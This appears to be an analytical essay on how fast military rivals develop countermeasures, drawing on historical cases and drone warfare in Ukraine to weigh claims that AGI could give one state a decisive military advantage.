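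Procurement also delayed better vehicles. In February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq asked for 1,169 trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect blasts, a design South Africa had used since the 1970s. The request stalled, and the trucks did not arrive in large numbers until late 2007, after the secretary of defense made them his top priority. Roadside bombs caused at least half of American combat deaths in Iraq. They never drove the army off the roads, though they surely helped turn Americans against the war.

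The United States had by far the better laboratories, but it was the side that struggled to adapt. Its opponents could change a trigger in a few weeks at most, since they needed only a handful of parts and no one's approval. Better research would have helped the Americans find each new jamming signal, but they would still have had to install jammers on thousands of vehicles.

### Twenty years of noisy submarines

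The Soviet Union's slow response to American submarine tracking is the strongest counterexample to the idea that great powers adapt quickly. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how the US Navy tracked submarines with SOSUS, lines of underwater microphones placed to listen in the layer of the ocean where sound travels slowest. Sound slows as seawater gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend toward the slow layer in between and can travel along it for hundreds of miles.

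SOSUS located submarines only roughly, but well enough to direct aircraft and quiet American submarines to the right area. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. An American submarine could detect one on the way and sometimes follow it for its entire patrol. American submarines followed Soviet ones so often that they collided with them at least three times in 1970 alone.

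The Soviet Union had two good countermeasures available. One was a longer-range missile that would let submarines stay close to home. The Delta class, which carried such missiles, entered service in 1973 and could patrol waters that the Soviet fleet protected. The other was to make the submarines quieter, which took much longer. Cote reports that the US Navy had expected a serious quieting effort for 20 years. As late as 1976, Navy experts lost credibility because new Soviet submarines were not quiet, as they had predicted they would be. The Victor III, which appeared in 1978, was the first to surprise the Navy with its quietness, and the Akula could evade SOSUS by the mid-1980s.

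The main obstacles to quieter Soviet submarines were testing and manufacturing rather than basic science. In 1965 Robert Morse, the US Navy's research chief, told Congress that there were "no secrets or no real magic" in American quieting. It came from many small improvements, made by checking how every pump and machine was mounted. The United States also tested its submarines against its own listening network, which revealed faults that designers could then fix. The Soviet Union had nothing comparable to test against at home. It also had trouble with manufacturing, and bought precision milling machines from the Japanese company Toshiba to make quieter propellers.

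Soviet leaders may also not have known how badly they were doing. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, write that American leaders hid their tracking ability because they feared countermeasures such as quieter submarines, and that this fear proved justified when a spy ring revealed the ability. But ignorance can explain only part of the delay. John Walker, the US Navy communications specialist at the center of the ring, began selling secrets around the end of 1967. If his first deliveries made the problem plain, it still took another decade for the Victor III to go to sea.

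The United States did something similar with stealth aircraft by a different method. According to Green and Long, it let the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft worked but fed it false information about how they worked. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. A later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020), argues that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability when it doubts that its rival can respond. Britain's decision to withhold the foil fits this argument, because Germany could have copied the foil using only scissors.

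The Delta submarines may not have been purely a response to American tracking. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, links their move into home waters to improvements in Western methods, but adds that it also suited a longstanding Soviet preference for defense. Cote warns that telling history as challenge and response makes one side's move look like the cause of the other's, and that his own account establishes only what happened and when. Much of the evidence on tracking also remains secret. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, notes that Long and Green often rely on words such as "likely" and "could have."

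The American Navy, by contrast, sometimes reacted to threats that never arrived. In 1972 it started improving its torpedoes because a fast, deep-diving Soviet submarine, the Alfa, seemed likely to outrun them. The Alfa program failed, but the better torpedoes worked well against the more common Soviet submarines. The Navy also tried to get around the Delta's countermeasure with ships that towed long lines of microphones and submarines that waited near Soviet ports. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt "very comfortable" about his ability to hit the Soviet missile submarines at short notice. Most public assessments at the time were much more pessimistic.

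No war broke out, so the tracking advantage was never tested in combat. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time. They mention that during the 1960s the Soviet Union hardened its missile silos and cut the time it needed to launch from hours to minutes. It therefore protected this part of its nuclear force fairly quickly, even though it neglected another part for two decades.

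### When states do not react

Albert Wohlstetter made a more general objection in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), arguing that a rival's buildup may provoke no reaction at all because the response would cost too much or help too little. A major example, which he returned to in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974), was McNamara's decision not to answer the Soviet missile buildup with a heavy defense.

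In the 1950s the United States spent heavily on defenses against bombers, partly because early studies assumed that it would not face intercontinental missiles before the late 1960s. The Soviet Union tested one in 1957. An accurate forecast might have discouraged such a large bomber defense program.

Wohlstetter also checked how well the United States foresaw Soviet deployments, using 51 long-range predictions from the annual statements of American defense secretaries between 1962 and 1971. The midpoint of the predicted range was too high in only two cases. For intercontinental missiles, the actual increase averaged three times the midpoint estimate, and the forecasts did not improve systematically as information accumulated. American leaders kept expecting Soviet missile construction to slow down, even though the United States could photograph the sites from space. This is discouraging for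 a follower who relies on early warning.

His evidence concerns budgets and numbers of missiles and bombers, so it is of little use in judging how fast engineers can counter a particular device. A state may refuse to match its rival's missiles and still dig better shelters against them. The research institute NIPP (2021) later found more cases in which either the United States or the Soviet Union acted and the other did not, though it mainly aimed to rebut the claim that the United States drives arms races.

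Wohlstetter wrote that the action-reaction theory of arms races is only a "portentous tautology" if a "reaction" can include doing nothing or cutting spending. The claim that every weapon meets a countermeasure has the same weakness if it counts countermeasures that arrive ten years late.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. The Soviet Union responded by building its own, which could not stop an American bomb but might eventually deter its use. Spies had supplied the American design, so most of the four years went into finding uranium and building plutonium plants. A few weeks before the test, American intelligence still thought 1953 was the most probable date.

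In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy gave a political explanation for American restraint, but the arsenal was also small. The United States had about 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948, with few aircraft able to carry them. In May 1949 a panel of American officers estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They did not think it would force a surrender by itself or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe.

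The American nuclear monopoly shows that a state can be the only owner of a revolutionary weapon for four years and still be unable to impose its will on its main rival. It is weaker evidence that a leading state would hold back if it could disarm a rival quickly and with little harm to itself. No American president had that option in the 1940s, and some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for threatening war while the monopoly lasted.

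### Limits of the record

These cases are famous partly because both sides survived long enough to respond. When a weapon helps win a war in a few weeks, the loser may never field a countermeasure, leaving historians no lag to measure. France surrendered about six weeks after the German attack in May 1940. A list of well-known countermeasures omits such defeats and makes adaptation look more reliable than it was. It also omits weapons that nobody built because the countermeasure was obvious in advance, and including those would have supported the skeptics. Secrecy distorts the record further, since a government that has tracked its rival's submarines for decades has good reason not to reveal it.

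None of these contests involved a state whose research had suddenly become many times faster than its rival's. British and German scientists discovered radar-blinding foil independently, and both sides had homing torpedoes in 1943. Where one side was well ahead, as the United States was in submarine quieting, the lead came from years of engineering at ordinary speed. A state that was behind could understand what it found in its rival's technical literature, stolen designs or crashed bombers. The British, who already understood radio filters, needed 13 days to fix their jammers after the crash in Dorset.

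## The war in Ukraine: adaptation measured in weeks

Since 2022, Russian and Ukrainian engineers have routinely made quick fixes like the British one of 1940, mostly to drones and to the equipment that stops them. Electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington said "any advantage you get is temporary" in an interview for *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026).

Most of this contest involves two types of drone. First-person-view (FPV) drones are small aircraft that an operator, usually wearing video goggles, flies into a target near the front. The Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, is a larger drone that carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms for hundreds of kilometers and explodes on impact.

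### From radio control to onboard guidance

In the first year of the war, most drones were commercial quadcopters that took commands on a standard frequency, so a jammer on that frequency could cut them off from their operators. Within months, users of the popular Mavic, made by the Chinese company DJI, had new firmware that let them change frequencies, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*.

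FPV drones remained vulnerable for longer. Their radio links are weak, and the jammer is often next to the target while the operator is kilometers away. If the operator is 5 kilometers from the drone, the jammer is 500 meters from it, and both transmit at the same power, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger when it reaches the drone, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. This disadvantage grows as the drone approaches the target, when the operator most needs to steer it.

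*Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) describes how Ukrainian programmers responded to Russian jamming of the control link. In spring 2024 they distributed two pieces of custom firmware, MILELRS and MILBETA, which encrypted the link, switched channels and let a drone use several receivers at once. The firmware ran on commercial parts that soldiers already had. Ukrainian drones stopped falling out of the sky, and the Russians switched to jamming the video that the drones sent back, so operators could still steer a drone but couldn't see where it was going.

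Ukrainian engineers moved the video to much higher frequencies, where satellite signals help hide it, or relayed it through a second drone. Relays make the picture worse, and both methods give soldiers at the front more equipment to configure. Video jamming was still a problem in 2026.

Jamming also has drawbacks for the side that does it. A jammer disrupts friendly drones along with the enemy's, and the enemy can trace its transmissions to locate the antenna. Ukrainian soldiers told Schwennesen and colleagues that they sometimes switched off their jammers so that neighboring units could fly drones, which left them more exposed to Russian attack.

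Fiber-optic drones defeated jamming by sending commands and video through a thin glass cable that unwinds as the drone flies, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. By September 2026, their share of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard had risen from about 20 percent to 70 percent (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). However, each drone has to carry its spool and can fly no farther than the length of its cable.

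Onboard guidance is another way around jamming. With Ukraine's TFL-1 module, a person chooses the target, and the drone can finish the attack by itself if the link fails (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*). Jammers near the target are much less useful because the drone no longer needs its operator by the time it reaches them. The added computer costs money, and someone still has to find the target. Most cheap attack drones have cameras too crude for searching, so they rely on more expensive scout drones, which are easier to shoot down.

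### Nets, dispersal and interceptors

As jamming became less reliable, both armies turned to physical protection. Ukrainian troops hang nets over important supply roads and move at night, in bad weather or under trees. Russia often sends infantry forward in groups of two to five. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu describes a no-man's-land that extends about six miles on each side of the front line.

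These measures keep soldiers alive but make attacking very hard. Drones spot any large group of troops or vehicles as it forms, so an advance of a hundred meters can take days or weeks to prepare, according to Meduza. Israel's army, which is far richer than its opponent, had the same problem in southern Lebanon. Its vehicles have systems that shoot down incoming missiles, but these did not work against Hezbollah's fiber-optic drones, so the army scattered its vehicles, fitted them with metal screens and covered its supply routes with nets.

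Ukraine's best countermeasure against the Geran was another drone, a small, fast quadcopter. Ukraine built a network of radars, microphones and cameras to track incoming Gerans and direct the quadcopters toward them. Just Security reports that one such interceptor, the Sting, costs about $2,500, compared with more than $3 million for a Patriot missile. Kasapoğlu estimates that a propeller-driven Shahed costs $20,000 to $30,000. At the midpoint of that range, and if every shot hits, Ukraine spends 10 cents for each dollar of drone it destroys with a Sting and at least $120 with a Patriot.

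Some interceptors miss, and some of their targets are decoys. By March 2026 foam-and-plywood decoys made up about a third of Russia's mass attacks, according to Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). Even so, Ukraine could use several interceptors for each Geran it destroyed and still spend less than Russia.

Ukraine took years to make interceptor drones common. A Ukrainian officer told a conference in 2023 that his side was already using FPV drones to bring down larger Russian ones. In February 2026, Ukraine's air force credited interceptors with a third of the drones it destroyed (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*).

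### Excalibur and the eight-week upgrade

The most quoted figure for Russian adaptation concerns Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by GPS. Daniel Patt, a former official of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, testified to a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee on 13 March 2024 (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, Patt 2024). He said that 70 percent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 percent did after six weeks, because Russia had adapted its electronic warfare systems. That drop raised the average number of shells needed for one hit from about 1.4 to about 17.

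In a footnote, Patt credits this and other examples from Ukraine to Jack Watling, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. Patt doesn't say when the six weeks began, how many shells Ukraine fired or who counted the hits. Soldiers also told Schwennesen and colleagues that Excalibur and other GPS-guided weapons could not cope with the jamming at the front, so the drop in accuracy is well supported, but the exact percentages are less certain.

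Excalibur is also one of the few cases in this war in which one side had a clearly more advanced weapon. GPS signals are faint when they reach Earth, so Russia could respond by adjusting powerful jammers it already owned instead of building an equivalent shell. That is about the easiest kind of countermeasure for a follower.

Patt also said that a new weapon in Ukraine was most effective for about two weeks before countermeasures appeared, and that a radio lasted about three months before soldiers had to reprogram or replace it. Speakers at the 2023 conference of electronic warfare specialists gave a similar estimate, which Breaking Defense's *'They're also learning'* (2023) summarized as an upgrade about every eight weeks. "Whatever I show you becomes obsolete in the next two months," said Iaroslav Kalinin, the Ukrainian officer who described the early interceptors.

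Adaptation also depends on who is allowed to change the software. According to Patt, Ukrainian units with their own programmers achieved about 50 percent efficiency with their drones, while units that waited for a company to make changes struggled to reach 20 percent. Russia had a similar problem. The developer of Kuznechik, a Russian encrypted drone link, saw the need for one in 2023, before Ukraine's firmware spread, but procurement officials at first ridiculed it.

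### Four years of changes to the Geran

The Geran's development gives a better idea of how quickly a country can change a weapon it makes by the thousand. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* reconstructs the changes, largely from Ukrainian reports on downed drones.

The Geran's satellite antenna changed most often. The drone navigates partly by satellite, and Ukraine jams the signal, so Russia uses antennas with several elements. A jammer's signal reaches each element at a slightly different moment, and a processor combines the elements' outputs so that the signal from that direction cancels out. An antenna with four elements can cancel three jammers in different directions, and one with 16 can cancel 15. Ukraine therefore has to add jammers in more places each time Russia adds elements.

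The Geran drone flew with a four-element antenna from 2022. By March 2024 other Russian weapons had an eight-element version, but CSIS could not establish whether the Geran had it too. Between February and May 2024, Ukraine's interception rate rose from 77 to 97 percent. An apparent Russian technical report blamed a flaw in the eight-element antenna, which was two four-element units side by side. It recommended arranging the eight elements in a circle. Gerans had a circular antenna from China by January 2025, a 16-element antenna by March and a different 16-element layout about three months later.

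CSIS concludes that Russia adapts the Geran drone "at a cadence measured in weeks rather than years." Its best evidence is a Geran that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025, a week after the drone's satellite receiver was installed. That shows how quickly a finished drone reached the front, but many design changes took much longer. The first known Geran with a mobile-phone modem appeared in November 2023. The modem was taped to the tail and probably reported the drone's position in flight. Nearly all Gerans had a modem by June 2025, 19 months later.

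The switch to a jet engine took the longest. An Iranian jet-powered Shahed appeared over Ukraine in January 2024, but leaked documents listed its price as $1.4 million, and Russia seems to have had little interest at the time, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026). Russia later put a Chinese jet engine in the existing airframe, but the airframe was too weak for the higher speed. In 2026 it introduced two stronger designs, the Geran-4, which can reach 500 kilometers per hour, and the Geran-5, which can reach 600. The propeller version reaches about 185.

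Ukraine's interceptors had made it worthwhile for Russia to switch to jet-powered drones. By May 2026, when Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones, Ukraine was shooting down around 95 percent of them, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. Russia launched about 300 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. On 31 August, Ukraine shot down only 79 percent of all drones, according to Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026).

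The drop from 95 to 79 percent roughly quadruples the share of drones that get through. At 95 percent, about 375 drones got through in all of May. In the last days of August, Russia launched more than 1,500 drones in four days. Ukraine intercepted 88 percent on 27 August and 79 percent four days later, so if those days were typical, between 180 and 315 drones got through in the four days. These counts come from the Ukrainian military and include decoys.

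Ukraine had known about jet-powered Shaheds for more than two years. An engineer working on interceptors told the Kyiv Independent that this warning had given his team time to build faster prototypes. Companies were testing jet-powered interceptors by June, and the first officially entered service on 21 August. But in early September an unnamed official said Ukraine had only a few hundred interceptors that could catch the newest Gerans, and needed thousands.

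Building more interceptors was only part of the problem. Eight Ukrainian manufacturers had said the previous winter that their interceptors were ready, but combat showed that speed alone was not enough to catch Russia's jet-powered drones (Mukhina, 2026, *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones*). The new Gerans can also fly at 7 to 10 kilometers, above the reach of short-range air defenses. In November a Ukrainian lawmaker argued that defenses against the fastest drones had to include missiles (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*).

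The jet-powered drones therefore had a window of several months, despite the long warning. They also had drawbacks for Russia. A jet engine costs about ten times as much as the old piston engine, and Russia's drone launches fell below 6,000 in June and below 5,000 in July.

Guided bombs followed a similar course. The Ukrainian outlet Texty counted bomb craters in satellite images and checked how many lay outside open fields, in places with more to hit. In one area in June 2025, this number was 1.3 times what random bombing would have produced. In another area between May and July 2026, it was about 2 to 3.5 times. Texty attributes the improvement to better antennas, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026). Accuracy slipped slightly over those three months, possibly because Ukraine's jammers were catching up. This is only a rough measure, because Texty did not know the actual targets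 and compared two different parts of the front.

### Why drones still cause most casualties

Despite countermeasures, drones cause 75 to 85 percent of casualties in the frontline zone, as Horowitz and colleagues reported in June 2026. Meduza argued the following month that no army had found a weapon that stops them.

The skeptics' claim can mean that rivals find a countermeasure to every version of a weapon, or to the whole class. The war in Ukraine supports the first reading well. Jamming defeated drones that used standard frequencies, and interceptors defeated most propeller-driven Gerans. But after more than four years, neither side has defeated small, cheap attack drones as a class.

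Armies sometimes defeat a whole class of drone. Ukraine lost nearly all of its Turkish Bayraktars, which are large and reusable, within months of the invasion because ordinary air defenses could detect and hit them. Calcara and coauthors had studied drones of roughly that size, and their prediction held up. Small drones are harder to detect and far too numerous to shoot down with conventional missiles.

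Cheap drones can also be useful even when most of them fail. Schwennesen and colleagues cite a RUSI assessment from December 2025 that fewer than 10 percent of Ukraine's long-range strike munitions reached their targets. Ukraine's main long-range drones cost up to $60,000 each, so at a 10 percent success rate, each one that gets through would cost up to $600,000. A cruise missile can cost several million. Even a countermeasure that stops nine drones out of ten may therefore fail to protect a defender's oil refineries.

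The casualty figure is also weak evidence about how well countermeasures work, because it is a share of all casualties. If nets and dispersal halved the losses from both drones and artillery, the drones' share would stay the same. Drones are deadly, but they have not won the war for either side, partly because people in basements and fortifications are hard to kill with them.

The stalemate on land depends partly on both armies having the same class of weapon, but the contest at sea has been much less equal. Ukraine began attacking Russian warships with explosive drone boats in October 2022, and Kasapoğlu estimates that its military has since destroyed or damaged about 30 percent of the naval forces centered on the Black Sea Fleet. Russia moved the fleet from Sevastopol to ports farther east, but Ukraine extended the boats' range and hit ships there as well. Ukraine's navy had lost most of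 its ships, yet it drove back a much larger navy, and Russia went years without an adequate countermeasure. Russian submarines carrying cruise missiles could still operate in the Black Sea, however.

Horowitz and colleagues go further and say that in early 2026 Ukraine was fielding new drones faster than Russia could develop effective countermeasures. Proponents expect a leader with AGI to do the same on a far larger scale. Ukraine's modest lead in adaptation speed helped it retake 78 square miles in five days in February, but Horowitz and colleagues call the gains small and doubt that they make a settlement more likely.

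### What AI has added so far

AI has changed the weapons in this war more clearly than it has changed the speed of designing them. Kasapoğlu uses "machine-speed" warfare mainly to mean that software helps armies find a target, decide and strike sooner. That doesn't necessarily help them design their next jammer any faster.

Some of the time saved is in training. Ukraine's interceptors steer themselves toward the target in the last part of the flight, so operators only have to launch them in the right direction, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026). Units can put new crews to work sooner, which shortens fielding rather than research.

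Language models help a little with repairs and adjustments. Schwennesen and colleagues report that operators and technicians increasingly use them, along with group chats, to solve configuration problems in the field. They don't estimate how much time this saves.

Published cycle lengths don't show an obvious speedup either. The specialists at the 2023 conference put the cycle at eight weeks. Schwennesen and colleagues give an average of six months, based on what the head of a sea-drone company told them in March 2025. They also quote the founder of an FPV manufacturer, who says Ukrainian firms improve their products weekly. These people were probably describing different things, from a software update to a new model, so we can't tell from their figures whether AI has shortened or lengthened the cycle.

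Autonomous weapons have taken years to develop. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that on 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance, a technology it began developing in 2023. Some Russian designs can now find, select and strike a target without an operator. Kryzhanivska also reports that analysts think Russia is flying jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate such systems for later attacks. If so, Russia is using up drones to collect data it cannot get in a laboratory.

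If such guidance works reliably, jamming will matter less, because the drone will need neither an operator nor satellites. Nets, decoys and interceptors would still work, at least against the first versions.

### A war between near-equals

Russia and Ukraine can adapt to each other quickly partly because they build their drones from similar parts. Both depend on China, the world's largest drone producer. Russia's Geran has used Chinese antennas, modems and jet engines. About 38 percent of Ukraine's drones relied on Chinese components in 2025, down from nearly all in the first year of the war, according to Horowitz and colleagues. But Schwennesen and colleagues cite an industry assessment that only about a quarter of the flight controllers, motors and thermal cameras were made in Ukraine.

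Each side also learns from the other's equipment. Russian engineers recovered the Ukrainian firmware that had beaten their jammers and have worked hard to use it themselves. Russia now has its own interceptor drone, the Yolka. In December 2025, Kirichenko argued in *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war* that Russia had pulled ahead. Six months later, Horowitz and colleagues thought Ukraine had reversed the trend, and by the end of the summer Russia's jets were outrunning Ukraine's interceptors. A lead that changes hands this often is too small to show what would happen to a side that was years behind.

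Ukraine and Russia organize this work differently. Ukraine relies on small teams close to the front, and Schwennesen and colleagues think it usually finds fixes sooner. Russia is slower to adopt a fix but can then produce it in much larger numbers.

A follower facing a leader with AGI might lack several things that helped both armies in Ukraine. It might not understand the wreckage it recovered, and it might be unable to buy the parts for a copy, especially if the leader or its allies made them. It would also need time to adapt. Russia first planned to win in 2022 with columns of tanks, and most of the adaptation described here happened only because that plan failed.

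## The argument that AGI research would outrun adaptation

Russia and Ukraine have kept adapting to each other partly because neither has fallen far behind. People who argue that AI could give one side a decisive advantage expect the other side to fall decades behind within a few years. The best-known statement of their case is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expects a century of progress in less than a decade. At that pace, an army that began with horses and rifles would have tanks after a couple of years, supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then stealth aircraft and precision weapons. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much as the US-led coalition's lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years of military technology.

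If the leader makes a century of progress in a decade, its technology advances ten years for every calendar year. A follower still moving at the old pace falls nine years further behind each year, so a lead of two to three years in superintelligence becomes a lead of 18 to 27 years in weapons. A one-year lead becomes only nine years, unless the leader progresses even faster.

Suppose the follower then builds its own superintelligence and advances just as quickly. It stays 18 to 27 years behind in technology, but it gets each of the leader's weapons only two or three years after the leader does. That delay is ordinary by historical standards, and much shorter than the one between Israel's losses to Arab missiles in 1973 and its success against them in 1982. But the leader could invent, and perhaps build, an unprecedented amount in that time.

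### The premises and their weak points

Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on five premises:

1. AGI multiplies the research labor available to the leader.
2. Research labor is what limits progress in weapons.
3. The leader can turn its designs into fielded weapons.
4. The follower can neither copy those weapons nor counter them in time.
5. The resulting gap is decisive.

The argument requires research labor to multiply across all of weapons engineering, but AI has been better at some parts than others. Govind Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI could give one country a decisive advantage. He also describes the AI of 2026 as strong in coding and mathematics but poor at visual tasks and physical reasoning. He attributes the weakness to training data, because people seldom write down how everyday objects behave, and expects AI companies to pay for better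 data once it becomes valuable. If he is right, this weakness will delay the boom in weapons research but not prevent it.

Adding researchers also helps less when the delays come from something else. Pimpale grants that even an infinitely capable AI would stop speeding up a weapons program once it had to wait for people to run experiments.

The history of electricity gives some reason to doubt that the leader could field its designs quickly. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of Power*, found that electrical innovations took many decades to spread through the branches of the armed forces. A military's gains depended on its country's civilian electrical industry, skilled workers and infrastructure. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to take full advantage of electrification, while Britain became a leader. A state with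 superb AI but poor factories might likewise fail to take full advantage of its designs. Aschenbrenner answers that AI will automate the factories as well.

Skeptics' strongest argument is that rivals could copy or counter new weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence could give its first owner a decisive advantage only if military capability jumped very suddenly. If it improved gradually, other states could start their own projects and roughly keep up. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, expects AI built with current methods to take months to years to go from human level to far beyond it. Several projects might then be advancing at once, with none far ahead.

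The follower could also steal technology it cannot build itself. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney points out that the leader may never gain a large lead if the follower can still steal unsecured model weights (the files that make up a trained AI) late in the process. Pimpale describes how quickly ideas already leak between companies. Soon after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, competitors' next models did the same.

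Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) raises a related objection. It criticizes a scenario in which an AI system, not a state, gains overwhelming power, but the point applies to both. In the scenario, the leading AI's abilities grow rapidly while everyone else's economies and defenses stay roughly where they were, even though cures for cancer and aging arrive by 2029. A world with such medicine would presumably have better defenses too. This is a good objection to any forecast that leaves out the follower's progress, though it is weaker if the leader keeps its best AI to itself.

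Proponents reply that copying happens at human speed. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a country whose technology advances at 100 times the normal rate. Spies, leaks and reverse engineering would not become 100 times faster. If a stolen design took six months to reach the follower's engineers, the leader would have made another 50 years of normal progress by then.

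That reply works for stolen designs but not for stolen AI. A follower that stole the leader's model would gain the ability to do fast research, which is more useful than any one weapon. It would still need enough computer chips to run the model at scale, and Delaney notes that China, with fewer chips, might not be competitive even with the same models.

A follower that expects to lose the research race could try to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that great powers will sabotage or bomb a rival's AI data centers rather than let it build superintelligence alone. Delaney, who examines their proposal, estimates about a 25 percent chance that such threats or attacks would slow American AI development by at least six months. Pimpale thinks sabotage has to come early, because destroying data centers mainly prevents the training of new models, and running existing ones takes relatively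 little computing power.

Finally, a gap in technology may be huge without being decisive. Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could disable all of a rival's nuclear warheads. Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if the leader could stop all its rivals from developing stronger technology than its own, and might plausibly be willing to do so. By that standard, a victory in which the leader lost several cities would probably not count, since few governments would choose it.

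### The Gulf War

Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army in 1991 and plenty of time to dig in. According to Aschenbrenner, the coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. He puts coalition losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks destroyed. He credits guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors, tank sights and fighter jets, and stresses that none of this technology was "godlike."

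The military analyst Stephen Biddle had already challenged that explanation in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He argued that American technology was so effective because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes and American troops were skilled enough to exploit them. He pointed out that the US Marines lost fewer of their 1960s tanks than the Army lost of its modern M1A1s. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, a practice enemy with simulated Soviet-designed tanks almost always beat American units in M1A1s.

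Biddle studied in detail a battle fought on 26 February 1991 near a map line called 73 Easting, where an American cavalry regiment drove through a sandstorm into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard. The Iraqis fought back, but the Americans destroyed 113 armored vehicles and lost two, one to enemy fire and the other apparently to friendly fire.

The Iraqi crews had parked behind mounds of loose sand instead of digging their tanks into the ground. The mounds were the only features on a flat plain, so they showed American gunners where to aim, and American shells went straight through them. Iraqi observation posts also failed to report the attack, although a single word by radio would have been enough to warn the crews. After weeks of bombing, many crews mistook the first explosions for another air raid and ran from their tanks to the shelters.

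The US Army and a research institute had rebuilt the battle as a computer simulation, which let them rerun it with these errors corrected or with American equipment removed.

| Simulated battle | US vehicles lost, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| As fought, with both Iraqi errors | 2 |
| Iraqis get warning but stay behind sand mounds | About 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get warning | Almost 50 |
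| Both errors, but no American thermal sights | 16 |
| Both errors, but neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Both errors, but the Americans arrive strung out | More than 25 |

These results count against the claim that a lead of 20 to 30 years is enough to win. The same American troops with the same equipment lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles against a competent defense. The defenders' countermeasures required only shovels and a radio, which any follower has.

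But the simulation also supports the proponents in one respect. Correcting only one of the errors barely helped the Iraqis, because American technology could still exploit the other. When the simulated Americans had no thermal sights, Iraqis who got warning destroyed 39 vehicles even though they stayed behind their sand mounds. Biddle concluded that the more advanced the attacker's technology, the closer to perfect the defense must be. Armies have known for a century that they should dig in and post lookouts, but a follower facing a weapon it had never seen might not know what counted as a mistake.

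Biddle (1997) later explained in a reply to critics, *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, that apart from making the two errors, the simulated Iraqis fought as well as American troops. The simulated army that destroyed almost 50 vehicles was therefore far better than Iraq's real army, or most others.

One of the critics, Daryl Press, argued that either superior skill or superior technology alone would have produced a one-sided victory. Biddle answered that he was explaining why the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in its 1967 victory, not why the coalition won, which had surprised nobody. In the dispute about AGI, however, who wins matters at least as much as the losses. Biddle's evidence suggests that a skilled follower could inflict heavy losses on the leader, but not that it could avoid defeat. Heavy enough losses might still deter the leader from attacking.

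The battle also shows that a leader needs skill of its own. In the simulation, American losses rose more than tenfold when the regiment arrived spread out, as poorly trained units tend to. If the leader replaced its weapons every few months, its crews would have little time to master them. Autonomous weapons would reduce this problem, because software that has learned to operate one drone can operate thousands. Someone would still have to work out how to fight with them, though.

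### Pimpale on speed and cost

Pimpale's argument assumes less powerful AI than Aschenbrenner's. He sets his scenario in the mid-2030s, with AI that does most programming and routine office work and runs around the clock but is not necessarily superintelligent. The leader uses it to build satellites, interceptors and other systems that engineers already understand but that cost too much or take too long to deploy at the necessary scale. With enough of these systems, the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces and shoot down whatever survived.

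The follower would work on countermeasures, but in his longer essay Pimpale expects the leader to prepare counter-countermeasures much faster. He estimates a breakout time of two to five years, from when the leader has a sufficient lead in AI to when it could carry out such an attack.

That is much longer than the United States' present lead over China, which Pimpale puts at about seven months. If China stayed seven months behind, it would reach the leader's starting level of AI 17 to 53 months before the leader was ready. The lead would therefore have to grow. He thinks it could, because better AI speeds up AI research and because governments may stop secrets from leaking between laboratories.

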